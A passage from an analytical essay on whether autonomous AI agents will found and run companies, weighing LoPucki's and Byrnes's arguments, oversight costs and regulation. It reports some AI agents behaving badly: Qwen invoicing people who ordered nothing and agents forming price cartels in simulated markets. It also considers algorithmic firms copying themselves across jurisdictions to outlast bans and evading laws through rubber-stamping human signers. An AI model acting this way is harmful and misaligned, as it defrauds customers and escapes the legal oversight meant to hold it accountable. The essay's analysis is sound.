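Skyfall's firms have an owner who can overrule the software. Bayern thought removing such a person would add little risk, since with one willing human's help, software can already do most of what a company can. LoPucki disagreed, arguing that an entity without a human controller would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy.

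He used "ruthlessness" to mean that software without sympathy could use methods that even an unscrupulous person would refuse. Qwen's invoices to people who had ordered nothing fit this description, as do the price cartels in simulated markets. But Fable 5.2 wouldn't enter a false date of birth, and Luna excused 27 late arrivals. Current agents vary so much that ruthlessness seems to depend more on training and instructions than on the absence of a human boss. Ruthlessness isn't always profitable either, since it got Qwen blocked by its email provider.

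LoPucki's point about deterrence is stronger. A government can threaten a human owner with prison, and friends can shame them, but neither works on software. Fines could still deter a program that seeks profit, but only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company with $5,000 could make $50,000 from a fraud, with a 50% chance of losing everything it holds. On average it would end up with $27,500. Raising the fine to $1 million would make no difference, because the company could never pay it. A business worth millions would have more to lose, so it would be easier to deter.

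An algorithmic entity could copy itself into new jurisdictions cheaply. LoPucki notes that in some places a founder can set up a company in an hour, and in some for as little as $70. He imagines an entity that puts copies in ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning such entities, and says it could expect to survive in one, though that is only the average number of survivors. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 65%, and it would be lower if governments followed each other's example.

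Copies of an AI manager would share useful lessons immediately, which no chain of human-run shops can do, but they would also share faults. If 100 separate managers each have a 10% chance of failing, about ten will probably fail, whereas 100 copies with the same weakness may have a 10% chance of all being ruined by a single trick. Copies that sell the same thing would also compete with one another, and each copy would need its own bank account.

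### Will AIs run most companies?

In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that most reasons for answering "no" fail. His claim covers future AI of any design, not just language models, so the café's losses are weak evidence against it. He points to humans as proof that a physical system can found and run a company. If experience makes a good founder, he adds, an AI could have a thousand lifetimes of it.

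This is a strong argument that such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when anyone will build one or what it will cost. Trends in time horizons and computing prices are evidence about both, and they suggest it could take anywhere from a few years to much longer.

Some people reply that owners would rather stay in charge and ask an AI for advice. Byrnes likes this vision but thinks one person could end it by deciding to create 100,000 good businesses at once instead of one. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a small step in that direction. Its writer, Ethan Mollick, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes' work a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. Fable read the public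 agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues.

At an assumed price of $50 a month, Prebid Brief would need 34 subscribers to bring in $20,000 a year. That is a modest number, but agents have been worst at winning subscribers. Oversight would also be a problem at Byrnes's scale of 100,000 businesses, where Mollick's 20 minutes a month for each would total more than 33,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 200 people. The founder would have to hire those people or let most of the businesses run unwatched.

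For now, people who work closely with AI mostly prefer to supervise it. Skyfall's co-founder Kaheer Suleman said humans should always remain accountable to some extent, according to Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget*. The same article describes an Amazon warehouse system that moved workers between tasks every three minutes. Several managers asked engineers to switch it off because it ignored differences between workers. Amazon says these complaints came from a few managers early in the trial. METR learned during a visit to Anthropic that researchers there use the company's models mainly as assistants.

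These preferences could change once unattended businesses earn more than supervised ones. Suppose an owner spends five minutes a day approving the riskiest decision. At $30 an hour, that costs about $910 a year. For a firm that earns $200,000 a year, this is about 0.5% of earnings, and one good veto could save enough to cover decades of approvals. For a website that earns $1,000 a year, the approvals would take almost all the profit, and across 100,000 such websites they would cost $91 million a year.

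Competition would therefore push people out of the smallest and simplest businesses first. Greater capability may let an AI do nearly all the managing in a complex firm, but such a firm can best afford to keep a person and has the most to lose without one. Byrnes could still be right about most companies, even if people continue to oversee the larger ones.

### Accountable people and physical work

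Regulation is another reason to expect people to remain involved. Banks must identify their customers, Delaware's draft bill would require an owner who can switch the agent off, and Ohio's would bar AI from management. Byrnes replies that a company could evade such laws by having a human sign whatever the AI decides. He is probably right that this would let AIs run companies, but it would do less to let them own companies. A person who controls the bank account can usually take the money, and a person who is legally responsible has a reason to read documents before signing them.

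*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history not offered as a prediction, combines the two views. In it, AI runs most new companies, but nearly every country still requires human directors, who leave much of their work to AI. Companies that no human controls, even in theory, remain a tiny fraction. The story illustrates how AI-run companies could become normal while AI-owned ones stay rare, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

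There is less evidence about what customers want. Fable's online businesses made 11 sales to strangers, but it is unclear whether the buyers knew that an AI was selling to them. Buyers may not care about that when they spend $9, but someone who pays $80,000 for a home extension will probably ask who will fix it if the roof leaks. An insurance policy or a deposit held by a third party might reassure them almost as well as a human owner would.

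Physical work may change more slowly than office work, but robots are improving too. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If the score were a success rate, the robot would complete three tasks in a row only about 27% of the time, and it might do worse in a real kitchen, which is less orderly than a simulated one.

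An agent can take on physical work without waiting for robots, because it can hire people, as Luna and Mona did. On a building site, though, it would also need someone to inspect the wiring before another worker closes the wall.
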